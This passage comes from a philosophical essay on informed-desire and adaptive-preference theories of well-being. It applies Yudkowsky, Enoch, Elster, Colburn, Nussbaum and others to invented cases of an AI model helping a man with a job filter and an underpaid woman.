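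Shemmer considers limiting the advisor to advice he could, at least in principle, justify to someone the person has good reason to trust. Suppose that A+ undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. He might want A to convert too, but A would have no good reason to. Shemmer thinks that even the most coherent version of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being. Still, the limit would be sensible for an assistant. If the assistant couldn't explain to the man's sister why he would be glad to see the distant jobs, it should not claim to know that he would.

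### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to artificial intelligence, asking what a machine far more capable than any person should aim at. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A while his "volition" is for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake, but simply giving him box A would not really help him.

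Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity as a whole would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He added that it should imagine we had grown up further together, because people form their views in company. These conditions change more than what people know. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

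He named three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable, each of which could occur in the relocation case:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. The man, fully informed, might be equally likely to stay or go.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. He might resent the town if he stayed and miss it if he left.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. He would agree at once that he wants to see the warehouse job one street past the boundary. He might need years of new experience before he agreed that he belonged in a city.

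When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky would have the machine leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He also thought that a distant extrapolation should count for much more as a warning than as an instruction. "Coherent" refers to agreement between people. According to his remark on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, the machine should act only on the parts of an extrapolation that cohere and keep options open elsewhere.

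Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for one person helping another. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to a genie that could grant any wish. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning Fred that his wish would kill him, then granting it anyway.

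An assistant with a job filter is much closer to the friend than to the genie. It knows the man from his messages, not a brain scan, and a mistake about his commute is unlikely to kill him. So by Yudkowsky's reasoning, it should explain the filter's effects and then accept his answer.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued for theories of this type by considering the alternatives. They imagined an all-powerful Golem Genie that literally carries out whatever moral theory it is given. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one pleasant experience. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. (Much weaker systems can also change the preferences they serve.) Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that people's present desires are too tangled and accidental to serve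 as the machine's goal.

Some writers see a better starting point in people's desires about their own desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. Ryan stopped desiring his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still did. If a machine worked from what people would want after resolving such conflicts, its goals might be simpler and more consistent, and different people's goals might move closer together. It could also allow for moral progress instead of preserving the faults in people's present values.

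Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they did not know which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, or whether any computer could perform the extrapolation. As a first step, they suggested drawing on the brain's two apparent systems for valuing things, a deliberate, goal-directed one and a cruder, habitual one that repeats whatever worked before. Where a person's choices conflict, researchers could treat some of them as cases where habit overrode deliberation, and try to infer the person's deliberate values.

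This would improve on models that treat every mistake as random. If the man always scrolls past distant jobs out of habit, a system might learn to discount the scrolling. The method would be less useful in the wage case, because the woman accepts her rate consistently and her deliberate judgement may itself have adapted.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), questioned whether defenders of informed preferences can justify their own theory. Checking your watch's battery makes sense when you want to know the time, because the time does not depend on your watch. But if your watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and a new battery would achieve nothing. Desire theorists hold that our desires make things good for us, so Enoch asks why they need to improve those desires first.

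Enoch suspected that theorists replace people's actual desires with informed ones because the actual desires give the wrong answers. If so, the theorists must already have an independent idea of the right answers, and desires no longer determine which answers are right.

Sobel replies that the purpose of requiring information is to find out what a person actually wants. Someone who wants a thing only because they misunderstand it wants, in a sense, what they falsely imagine it to be, and not the thing itself. Similarly, to find out which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester would make sure the person was equally hungry each time, have them clear their palate between flavours, and vary the order. The tester could do all this without any view about which flavour ought to win. Sobel adds that anyone rigging a theory to get convenient answers would be unlikely to choose full information,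 since critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch disputed this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right about ice cream, but it justifies only some ways of improving a person's preferences. It supports telling the man about the city's rent and what evenings there are like, but not making whatever other changes would bring his preferences into line with the developer's. A developer who included "and would want a more ambitious life" in the definition of an informed preference would have decided in advance what the man would prefer if informed.

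Another objection is that actual desires are enough. Henry Sidgwick, an early defender of informed desires, worried about things that turn to "dust and ashes" once we have them, so he required a perfect forecast of what getting them would be like. Heathwood needs no such forecast, because his theory already excludes desires that have faded by the time they are met. But a helper has to act beforehand, so whichever theory is correct, an assistant deciding whether to mention a job must estimate how the man would feel about it once he had it.

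### The same facts in different forms

Velleman objects to Brandt that there is no single correct way to represent the facts. The same information can be given in words, figures or images, and the form can affect what a person wants. An assistant could show the man a table of wages and rents, a photograph of a small flat at dusk, or a recording of somebody describing their first winter away. All three could be accurate and vivid, and each could leave him with a different wish. If so, there may be no single answer to what he would want once informed.

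A defender could require the person to consider the facts in every form and count only the desires that stay the same throughout. This might settle quite a few cases. In the rest, the defender could accept that several alternatives might be equally good for the person, as Railton was willing to say.

Railton also thought that what the informed self would want is more definite than it appears. We often know how one new belief would change a desire. Lonnie, for example, would certainly lose interest in milk if he learned what it would do to him. A large change in belief might consist of many such small steps. Railton conceded that this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, and called that "a big 'if'". Velleman's point gives some reason to doubt that order makes no difference. A man who sees the wages first may see the rest as drawbacks to put up with, while one who hears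 about the lonely winter first may see the wages as a bribe.

Philosophers can leave this unresolved, but an assistant has to choose how to present the information. It can tell the man that the filter hides forty jobs, or that it hides forty jobs, thirty-eight of which pay less than his last one. Both statements could be true, and the developer who chose between them would help determine the man's informed preference.

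### One person judging many lives

Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, observed that they seem to solve the old problem of comparing very different lives, such as a life in the church and a life at sea, when people have no common measure for them. A fully informed advisor would know what each life was like and could simply prefer one.

Rosati and Sobel both denied that anyone could be in that position, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person who had lived through many possible first kisses could no longer experience one the way someone who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, part of what the man's life at home is like for him comes from never having lived anywhere else, and an advisor who remembered thirty cities could not recapture that by returning to the town.

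In 1994 Sobel considered two ways round the problem, which the writer Gwern sets out in *Against utilitarianism*. If the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them, her memories of the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each one properly, but she will judge each from the perspective she has while living it. Those judgements may conflict, and somebody would still have to decide which of them counts.

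Gwern replies that the argument requires an advisor who never makes a mistake, a standard few moral theories could meet. Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Tupa, another thesis writer, doubts that the advisor has to live a life to judge it, because knowing enough facts about it may suffice. Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the objection altogether.

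For practical purposes, I would put most weight on Murphy's reply.

An assistant helping the man only has to compare staying where he is with taking one of a few particular jobs, not rank every life open to him. He could learn much of what he needs to know by spending a month in another town.

Rosati also worried that full information might change someone so much that they would deny that the informed person was really them, and see no reason to care what that person wanted. Shemmer reports that Rosati was unsure how far this objection goes. The informed person may keep their authority as long as they address the concerns that led the original person to want a better-informed view.

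### When an experience changes the judge

A month away might itself change what the man wants. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argued that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. A person cannot know how much they would value such an experience until they have had it, and by then they judge it with different values. Paul suggested that people facing these choices should consider whether they want to discover who they would become.

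Moving two hours away is a milder change than becoming a vampire, and people who have made such a move can describe it. But it could still change what the man cares about. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, shows why better information would not remove this difficulty. He describes a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve uses a scale from 0, for the outcome the artist considers worst, to 1, for the outcome he considers best. The artist rates his present life at 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He rates the banker's life at 0.3, but would rate it at 1 if he became the banker.

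Voorhoeve stipulates that the artist's preferences, and those the same person has after becoming a banker, are all informed and rational, so more facts cannot settle which should count. If we use the artist's preferences, we judge the banker's life by values the banker no longer has. If we use the banker's, we ignore the artist's interest in deciding what sort of person to become. Voorhoeve concludes that a list of goods recognised by people with different outlooks may be a better measure of welfare.

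In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt had they never led it. On this view, the man's present dislike of city life has no bearing on how good that life would be for him.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), offered a compromise. A person deciding what to do should take a weighted sum of how their past, present and future selves value each option:

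U(option) = w₁ · u(past) + w₂ · u(present) + w₃ · u(future)

The future self is who the person would become if they took that option. These invented scores, out of 10, show how this could work in the relocation case.

| Self | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 6 | 4 |
| Present | 8 | 3 |
| Future | 6 (having stayed) | 9 (having moved) |

If the man gives his past self a weight of 0.1, his present self 0.6 and his future self 0.3, staying wins:

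- Staying: 0.6 + 4.8 + 1.8 = 7.2
- Moving: 0.4 + 1.8 + 2.7 = 4.9

If he gives his present self 0.2 and his future self 0.7, moving wins:

- Staying: 0.6 + 1.6 + 4.2 = 6.4
- Moving: 0.4 + 0.6 + 6.3 = 7.3

The facts about both towns are the same in the two calculations. With the past self's weight fixed at 0.1, the man should stay if his present self's weight is above about 0.31 and move otherwise.

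Pettigrew can also answer Paul's point that the man doesn't know how he would feel, because the man can assign probabilities to the different people he might become. If he would rate the move at 9 if he settled in happily and at 2 if he were homesick, then even under the second set of weights he should move only if he is more than about 82 per cent sure of settling in.

The calculation assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another, which is hard to establish. It also doesn't settle who should set the weights. Pettigrew was describing how people might decide for themselves. If a developer built a weight of 0.7 for the future self into an assistant, the assistant would press many contented people to move, and it could truthfully tell each of them that they would probably be glad later that they had moved.

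### What information leaves in place

The wage case raises a different difficulty. Suppose the woman knows what the men earn, has a realistic idea of her chances of a rise, and reasons carefully. She has covered for a colleague at the higher rate, so by Mill's standard she has experience of both rates. She seems to meet every condition that Mill, Brandt and Harsanyi set, and she still calmly says that her rate is fine.

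Advice from the woman's informed self might do no better. That self would know far more about pay than she does but would start out caring about the same things. If she has never thought of the men's rate as something she could claim, knowing more might not make her informed self want her to claim it. Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes becoming the person one wishes to be, so it would help her only if she wished she stood up for herself more.

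Anita Superson developed this objection in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005). Deformed desires are desires that oppression has produced in its victims and that are against their interests, such as a woman's desire to be subservient to her husband. Superson argued that the usual tests do not exclude them, because a woman can still have them when she is fully informed, has no mental disorder and reasons well. Inspired by Kant, she proposed a further condition that it must be rational for a person who appreciates her own equal worth to have the desire.

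Defenders of informed preferences could reply that being informed takes more than seeing a payslip. If the woman understood how she had come to expect less, who profits from it, and how other women felt once they expected more, she might well start to mind. Railton thought that people's beliefs and desires tend to vary together, so a large change in what she believes could change what she wants. Whether it would is partly an empirical question, and researchers could study it by checking whether people still want what they asked for after seeing the results.

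Superson's condition would catch cases in which no amount of information has this effect, but it is hard to present as more information. Sobel's argument justified telling people what their options are like, whereas "a woman's work is worth as much as a man's" is a claim about value. A theorist who adds that claim because informed desires would otherwise give the wrong answer is doing what Enoch complained of. If the theorist insists that the woman's equal worth is true, and that someone who fails to appreciate it is ignorant of something important, then the helper needs a view about what people are worth and can no longer claim to take the whole standard from the woman herself.

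Even this might not change her answer. She may agree that she is worth as much as the men, think the employer unfair, and still care more about a quiet life than about the money. An assistant guided by informed preferences would tell her the men's rate, ask whether she wanted help asking for the same, and make sure she knew what a rise would involve. If she understood all of that, as well as how she came to expect so little, and still asked for longer hours, the assistant would have no further reason to doubt her.

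## The case for judging a preference by how it was formed

If the woman in the wage case understands her situation and still says her rate is fine, a helper who remains uneasy has to explain what is wrong. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that when a preference is genuine and its content is not troubling, only its history can weaken the consent based on it. On this view, a helper may have reason to defer less to one person than to another who wants the same thing. But outside influences partly shape everyone's preferences, so defenders of the view have to say which histories matter.

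### Elster on adaptation

Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, starts from the discomfort of wanting many things one cannot have. Adaptation is a psychological mechanism that relieves this discomfort by changing what the person wants, without the person noticing. Elster calls the process causal because the person does not intend the change.

A Stoic can reach the same contentment on purpose. He sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and trains himself to want less. Elster calls this character planning, and thinks it leaves the Stoic's autonomy intact because he is acting on a desire about his own desires. The results sometimes differ too. Adaptation tends to leave people wanting even less than they could get. People who adapt also usually disparage what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to appreciate what is available. Elster imagines a man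 in a less than perfect marriage, who can dwell either on the faults of the women who rejected him or on the good points of the one who accepted him. In general, though, Elster thinks we can tell adaptation from planning only by finding out how the preference was formed.

Learning changes preferences as well, and Elster does not object to that. He considers a farm worker who prefers the countryside, moves to a city, and comes to prefer city life. Moving back will reverse the new preference if the worker had merely got used to his surroundings, but will not by itself do so if he had learned what city life offers. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since addictions can also be hard to reverse.

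The man in the relocation case could try it by spending a month in another town and seeing whether he still wanted to return there some weeks after he got home. In the wage case, suppose the woman valued the higher rate while covering for a colleague and stopped wanting it when the month ended. Her wants would seem to change with her pay. If she never cared about the extra money, we learn much less from the month.

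Elster also sees a drawback in gathering experience for its own sake. People who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make a better-informed choice between town and country, but he thinks they would have less character.

The relocation filter is closest to what Elster calls precommitment, in which a person deliberately limits their own options because of what they already want. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, by contrast, the restriction causes the wish. But Elster warns that a precommitment can also end up sustaining the wish that led to it. After three years of seeing only local jobs, the man may dislike the idea of moving mainly because he never sees a reason to.

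In the wage case, Elster would not infer that the employer produced the woman's contentment just because the employer gains from it. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, he doubts that rulers can deliberately instil such attitudes in their subjects. Resentment is dangerous for rulers, but Elster thinks subjects adapt because it is also hard for them to live with. So a critic does not have to show that anyone deceived the woman.

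### Was the person free to want something else?

Elster could not say in general what makes a want autonomous, but he offered a test for ruling out adaptation. If someone wants to do something they are free to do, and knows they are also free not to do it, necessity cannot have produced the want. The man passes this test if he knows he could take a job elsewhere, but the woman does not, because nobody has offered her the men's rate permanently.

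Failing this test does not prove that she has adapted. Elster suggests that the number of things a person wants but cannot have also matters. If she complains about her shifts and her manager but can change neither, she evidently still has some wants she cannot satisfy, which makes it a little more likely that she has judged her pay for herself.

Elster tentatively added a condition on how preferences may change when a person's options do. Call the options before and after the change S₁ and S₂, and write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y while facing S₁. If the preferences are autonomous, there should be no x and y for which:

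*x P₁ y and y P₂ x*

This condition allows a preference to fade into indifference but not to reverse. Suppose a dancer who prefers dancing to running a bookshop injures her ankle, has to give up her career, and calmly takes over a shop. She meets the condition if she now thinks either life would suit her equally well, which Elster would regard as a sign of real Stoic self-mastery. She fails it if she says she would choose the shop even with a sound ankle.

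This seems too strict, since she may have found out that she loves selling books. Elster accepts that learning can properly change a preference, so he would have to make an exception for her. But to do that he would need to know how her preference changed, and the condition was meant for cases where we don't know that.

Freeing people from adaptation can also make them less happy. Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that villagers rate village life at 8 and life in a factory town at 5. Once they live in the town they want more, and they rate the village at 3, the town at 6, and a richer town that does not yet exist at 9. They would refuse to go back, yet their satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 6. A utilitarian who relies on these ratings must count the change as a loss, while one who relies only on rankings cannot say whether it was good or bad,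 because people preferred the village before they moved and the town afterwards.

Elster rejects both answers because he thinks a large gain in autonomy can be worth a small loss of satisfaction. He does not say how to weigh the two, and he concedes that some of the frustration might come from exaggerated hopes rather than new wants. The problem is worse in the wage case, because if an assistant taught the woman to resent her wage but could not get her a higher one, she would have the villagers' frustration without their gains.

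### Hidden causes and unjust causes

In his book, Elster treated autonomy as what remains after excluding the bad ways of forming desires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need some idea of autonomy to say which ways are bad. Adaptation also can't be bad simply because it is unconscious, because people rarely choose to become hungry or sleepy, and we don't think worse of their desire for food or sleep.

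For Colburn, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. Covert influences undermine autonomy. An influence is covert if it could explain a person's preference only while hidden from that person. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. If people learned of the trick, they would either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the advertisement alone would no longer explain a desire they sincerely stood by.

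The fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because he cannot reach them. But the Stoic can describe exactly what he did and still be content. The dancer can too, if she can say that she stopped wanting to dance because she couldn't, and that it was a relief.

Whether the woman's preference is autonomous depends on how she came to accept her rate. Perhaps she thinks she accepts it because money matters little to her, when really she has never been able to imagine earning more. If she could not keep the preference after realising this, Colburn would say it was not autonomous. But if she once longed for the men's rate and deliberately taught herself to stop, she knows why she accepts her own, and her preference seems to count as autonomous as long as she would approve of the change on reflection. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about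 such cases, in which people with desperately few options knowingly extinguish their own desires.

Another test lets people judge their own preferences. According to Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), the philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 asking whether people would endorse their preferences if they reflected on what had caused them. The woman would look back over her working life and either stand by her attitude to pay or reject it as something her employers had trained into her.

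Enoch objects that oppression can affect the standards a person uses in this reflection. He describes a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of this wholeheartedly, without any inner protest. She would count as autonomous under a test like Christman's, but Enoch thinks the lack of protest makes her less so. Yet he does not think the content of her preference alone determines whether she is autonomous. Another woman might make the same sacrifice purely out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of women, and Enoch would not call that a failure of autonomy.

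Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous when an injustice to the person who holds it helped cause it "in the appropriate way". The preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part. He explains the phrase with the example of a kidnapper who locks someone in a room with a piano for years. If the victim comes to love playing and continues after being released, Enoch does not think the crime makes the love of music any less the victim's own. He also thinks people can make a suspect preference their own, perhaps by recognising the injustice behind it and endorsing the preference anyway.

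Before applying any of this to the woman, a helper needs to know what she is comparing her rate with. Enoch points out that preferring the second-best option to the third when the best is out of reach is not adaptive. If the woman means only that her present rate is better than losing the job, she has made an ordinary choice between poor options. Her preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if she would no longer prefer the men's rate even if she could have it. An assistant could ask whether she would accept that rate if her employer offered it. I expect most people in her position would say yes. If she does, the assistant should look for ways to get it and need not speculate about her past.

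### Where the verdicts differ

The table assumes that the woman would give the less likely answer, and really has no wish for the men's rate.

| Account | The Stoic | The woman | The dancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Autonomous, because he planned the change | Suspect if she adapted without noticing | Suspect if her calm is sour grapes, but not if she planned it or learned to like the shop |
| Colburn | Autonomous if he would endorse his ideal on reflection | Not autonomous if the explanation has to stay hidden from her | Autonomous if she can know why she changed and still stand by it |
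| Christman | Autonomous if he accepts how he came to want less | Autonomous if she accepts how she came to want less | Autonomous if she accepts how she came to want less |
| Enoch | No deficit from injustice, unless injustice limited his options | Less than fully autonomous, unless she has made the preference her own | No deficit from injustice if her injury was an accident |

These philosophers disagree even about a Stoic slave, as Epictetus once was, who trains himself not to want his freedom. Elster and Colburn would see him as planning his own character in full awareness. For Enoch, an injustice has shaped what he wants, and the preference becomes fully his only if he has made it his own. Voorhoeve gives a separate reason for doubt, which applies to free Stoics too. Someone who chose among possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy could not be truly committed to any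 cause or friend.

Enoch's account is harder to apply to the dancer if her fall was someone's fault, for example because the theatre had ignored a rotten stage. She would have adapted in the same way after slipping on ice, so the injustice may seem as incidental as the kidnapping was to the love of music. But Enoch also imagines a fox who stops wanting his grapes after Aesop steals them, and he says this preference is not autonomous, though the fox would presumably also have adapted to grapes that were naturally out of reach. Enoch admits that he cannot fully specify the right kind of causal link. The woman is a clearer case because she has adapted to the unfair pay itself.

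### Almost everyone chooses from what was there

Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. A woman who grew up far from any mountains may love swimming and have no interest in skiing. She can know that her upbringing shaped this preference and still have no reason to change it. Colburn argued that covert influence makes preferences defective, but Bruckner (2011) replied in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that the argument had not shown anything wrong with them.

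Enoch accepts much of this defence. People who keep chasing what they cannot have often do worse than people who adapt, and adapting can be a way to survive oppression. But he thinks adaptive preferences are usually irrational in one respect, even when adapting is wise overall. If somebody paid you to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, the misery of longing to dance gives the dancer a reason to get rid of the longing, but it does not show that dancing is any less worth wanting. Enoch does not think this irrationality makes the preferences any less the person's own.

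The swimmer example leads to a more general objection. People choose their work, food and friends from what they happen to encounter, so if we distrusted every preference formed this way, we would have hardly any left to trust. None of the main accounts goes that far. Elster objects only to preferences formed by one psychological mechanism, and Colburn only to those whose explanations have to stay hidden. Enoch admits that on some theories of justice his condition would imply that many preferences are far from fully autonomous, but he considers this a fault in our politics rather than in his theory.

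This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory less useful to a helper. If most people's preferences have some deficit, the helper has to judge which deficits are serious. Enoch's condition also counts only injustices to the person who has the preference. Suppose the woman's male colleague takes his higher pay for granted. The unfair pay scale shaped his expectations too, but it wronged only her, so only her preference is suspect. An assistant that followed the account would therefore question the underpaid more often than the well paid. Enoch insists that this isn't insulting, because the fault lies in the woman's circumstances and not in her agency, but users who got the extra questions might still feel insulted.

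### What a suspect history permits

Enoch thinks that a simple desire theory of well-being gives little reason to consider how a desire was formed. An itch gives you the same reason to scratch however you came by it. Colburn (2015) disagrees in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposing that satisfying a preference makes a life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. On this view, Heathwood's contented buyer of a gadget from a late-night advertisement may have gained nothing if the advertisement influenced him covertly. Enoch explains the loss differently. He thinks that shaping one's own life is part of a good life, and that choices that come from an unjustly caused preference do not add this good.

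Neither claim entitles a helper to take over. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word on one's own affairs, which he calls sovereignty. Adaptation can damage the first kind of autonomy without reducing sovereignty, so refusing to accept the woman's decision would violate the autonomy she still has. And if longer hours are the best she can get, withholding help with them would take away her best option without giving her a better one, which Enoch calls adding insult to injury.

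An assistant that considered how preferences were formed would therefore still help the woman ask for more hours. But if her preference has a suspect history, the assistant would also have some reason to mention pay again when circumstances change, for example when a colleague gets a pay rise. An assistant guided by informed preferences would have no such reason once she understood the facts.

The view applies more readily to developers. Elster was writing about how a society should choose between arrangements when officials add up many people's wants. A developer who trains a system on a million ratings does something similar. The developer could give less weight to contented answers from underpaid people without overruling anyone's decision about their own job.

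To judge a preference by how it was formed, the developer would need a record of how it arose, which a single request or rating does not provide. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that online platforms usually infer preferences from what people consume or whether they click "like". Many have stopped using ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. Neither kind of data shows whether a preference came from free choice, learning or resignation.

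A series of dated requests would be more informative. Suppose the woman asked in January how to get a rise, her employer refused in March, and in June she told the assistant that she had never wanted one. The June message looks like contentment on its own, but like sour grapes after the earlier request and refusal. Elster considered using sequences of past and present preferences this way, and thought they might identify people who adapt, because those people's wants vary with their options. He expected the evidence to be crude, since the same person may adapt at one time and not at another. This method would also miss a woman who had never wanted the higher rate, because her record would show no change.

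To apply Enoch's account, an assistant needs facts that may not appear in her messages, such as what her employer pays the men. Enoch thinks we can often recognise a plain injustice without a complete theory of justice, and unequal pay for the same work is a good candidate. Showing that the injustice caused her preference is much harder. The assistant would have to ask about her upbringing, her marriage and her earlier jobs, and Enoch warns that such an inquiry may be morally unacceptable.

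A less intrusive approach is to ask people in advance how they want their preferences to change. Franklin and colleagues call these wishes preference-change preferences, and they use Colburn's argument to explain why a system should not change what people want in ways they cannot detect. The man in the relocation case could tell his assistant, when he sets the filter, to ask him once a year whether he still wants it. The assistant would have his original reasons on file, so he could check whether they still applied.

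## The case for serving well-being rather than preference

A helper can object to the unequal pay in the wage case without knowing how the woman came to accept it. Sen, Nussbaum and the philosopher Serene Khader think some preferences are defective because of what the person prefers. On their view, a helper should consider how well a person's life is going, which may be quite different from how content the person is with it.

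### How contentment hides deprivation

Sen objected to measuring how well people are doing by how satisfied they are. People who have gone without something for years, or have always heard that it is not for people like them, often stop wanting it. They then express little dissatisfaction, and an official who relies on their reports will conclude that they need little. One of his examples, which Nussbaum repeats in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is a 1944 survey near Calcutta. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Nussbaum adds that privileged people's reports can mislead in the opposite way, because someone used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when the care stops.

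Sen also thought that deprivation matters regardless of how anyone feels about it. A person who cannot get enough food is badly off whether or not it upsets them. This would remain true if a government found a way to keep people cheerful on half rations.

Income is not a good measure either, because people need different amounts of it to do the same things. Someone who uses a wheelchair has to spend more than other people to get around equally well. Sen therefore proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. By this measure, the woman's lower rate leaves her worse off even if she never thinks about it, because she has to work longer than a man for the same weekly pay and has less time left for everything else.

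### Jayamma's wages

Jayamma, an Indian labourer whom Nussbaum describes, is close to a real version of the woman in the wage case. Her employers at a brick kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she knew how things were and expected them to stay that way. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework, and she did not see this as wrong either.

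Nussbaum compares Jayamma with Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti always thought the violence was bad, but she saw it as part of a woman's lot and not as a violation of her rights. Jayamma, by contrast, had to see that her situation was bad before she could see that she was entitled to a better one. The woman in the wage case might learn neither of these things from a payslip, since she would only find out what the men earn.

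Learning that they have a right to better treatment can make people less content. Nussbaum talked to malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum calls this realisation progress, even when the better treatment has not yet come.

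Elster welcomed the discontent of the Industrial Revolution for a similar reason, but Nussbaum thinks he could not explain why it was worth having. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she later gave up the idea. She did not plan the change, and she was never free to become a great singer, so by Elster's tests her new preference looks adaptive. Yet nobody thinks she should have kept longing to be one. Nussbaum says Elster's feudal peasants differ from her because they had stopped wanting things that people have a right to, such as political equality. Elster would have needed a theory of which goods are central to draw that distinction.

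This gives a helper a way to answer the objection that nearly all preferences come from a narrow set of options. A helper can leave alone the preference of the swimmer who never learned to ski, because nobody owed her the chance to ski, whereas the woman in the wage case was owed equal pay and didn't get it.

Nussbaum thinks that defenders of informed preferences also rely on a theory of goods without admitting it. Brandt, for example, described a wealthy man who had grown up poor and fatherless during the Depression. He was so anxious to save for his old age that he bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread, which made his family unhappy. Brandt called the man's desire to save exaggerated and expected it to shrink once he understood where it came from. Nussbaum asks how anyone could know it was exaggerated without a view about how much money a person ought to want.

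Nussbaum still argues that people are active, striving beings, and that respecting them includes giving some weight to what they want. She is replying to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who argued that satisfying a desire matters only because it brings pleasure or because the desire happens to point towards something good. The women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and would not go back, and this counts in favour of the water programme.

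### Ten things people should be able to do

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten central capabilities, which she arrives at by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. A society that fails to secure every capability for every citizen, up to some minimum level, is to that extent unjust, however rich it is. It cannot make up for neglecting one capability by providing more of another.

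| Capability | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Good health, enough food, adequate shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault, sexual and reproductive choice |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, enjoying and making works of one's own choice |
| Emotions | Loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without being stunted by fear |
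| Practical reason | Forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own |
| Affiliation | Living with others, and being treated as their equal without discrimination |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals and nature |
| Play | Laughing and enjoying recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, owning property, seeking work on equal terms |

Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and let citizens decide whether to use them. The Amish, for instance, believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but they support the right to vote. This distinction answers part of the charge of paternalism, because a person can have every capability on her list and decline to use most of them.

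It also separates the two invented cases. The man in the relocation case can move freely from place to place and has decided not to. As long as he can switch off the filter and could afford to move, he lacks nothing on the list. The woman cannot get equal pay by choosing it, so her contentment does not show that she has declined it. If her employer offered her the men's rate and she turned it down, her case would be much more like his.

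Nussbaum was writing about the principles a constitution should contain. Unlike a government, an assistant cannot secure equal pay for anyone, but it can help the woman ask for it. On Nussbaum's view, the fact that she does not want equal pay is a weaker reason against offering that help than it is on views that start from her preferences.

### Khader's alternative to "lacking autonomy"

Khader wrote about poor women in the global South and the development agencies that try to help them. She accepts that some of their preferences are bad for them, but she objects to the usual explanations of why. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive when three things are true:

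- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing
- the person formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing
- we believe the person might change it after examining it, and under better conditions.

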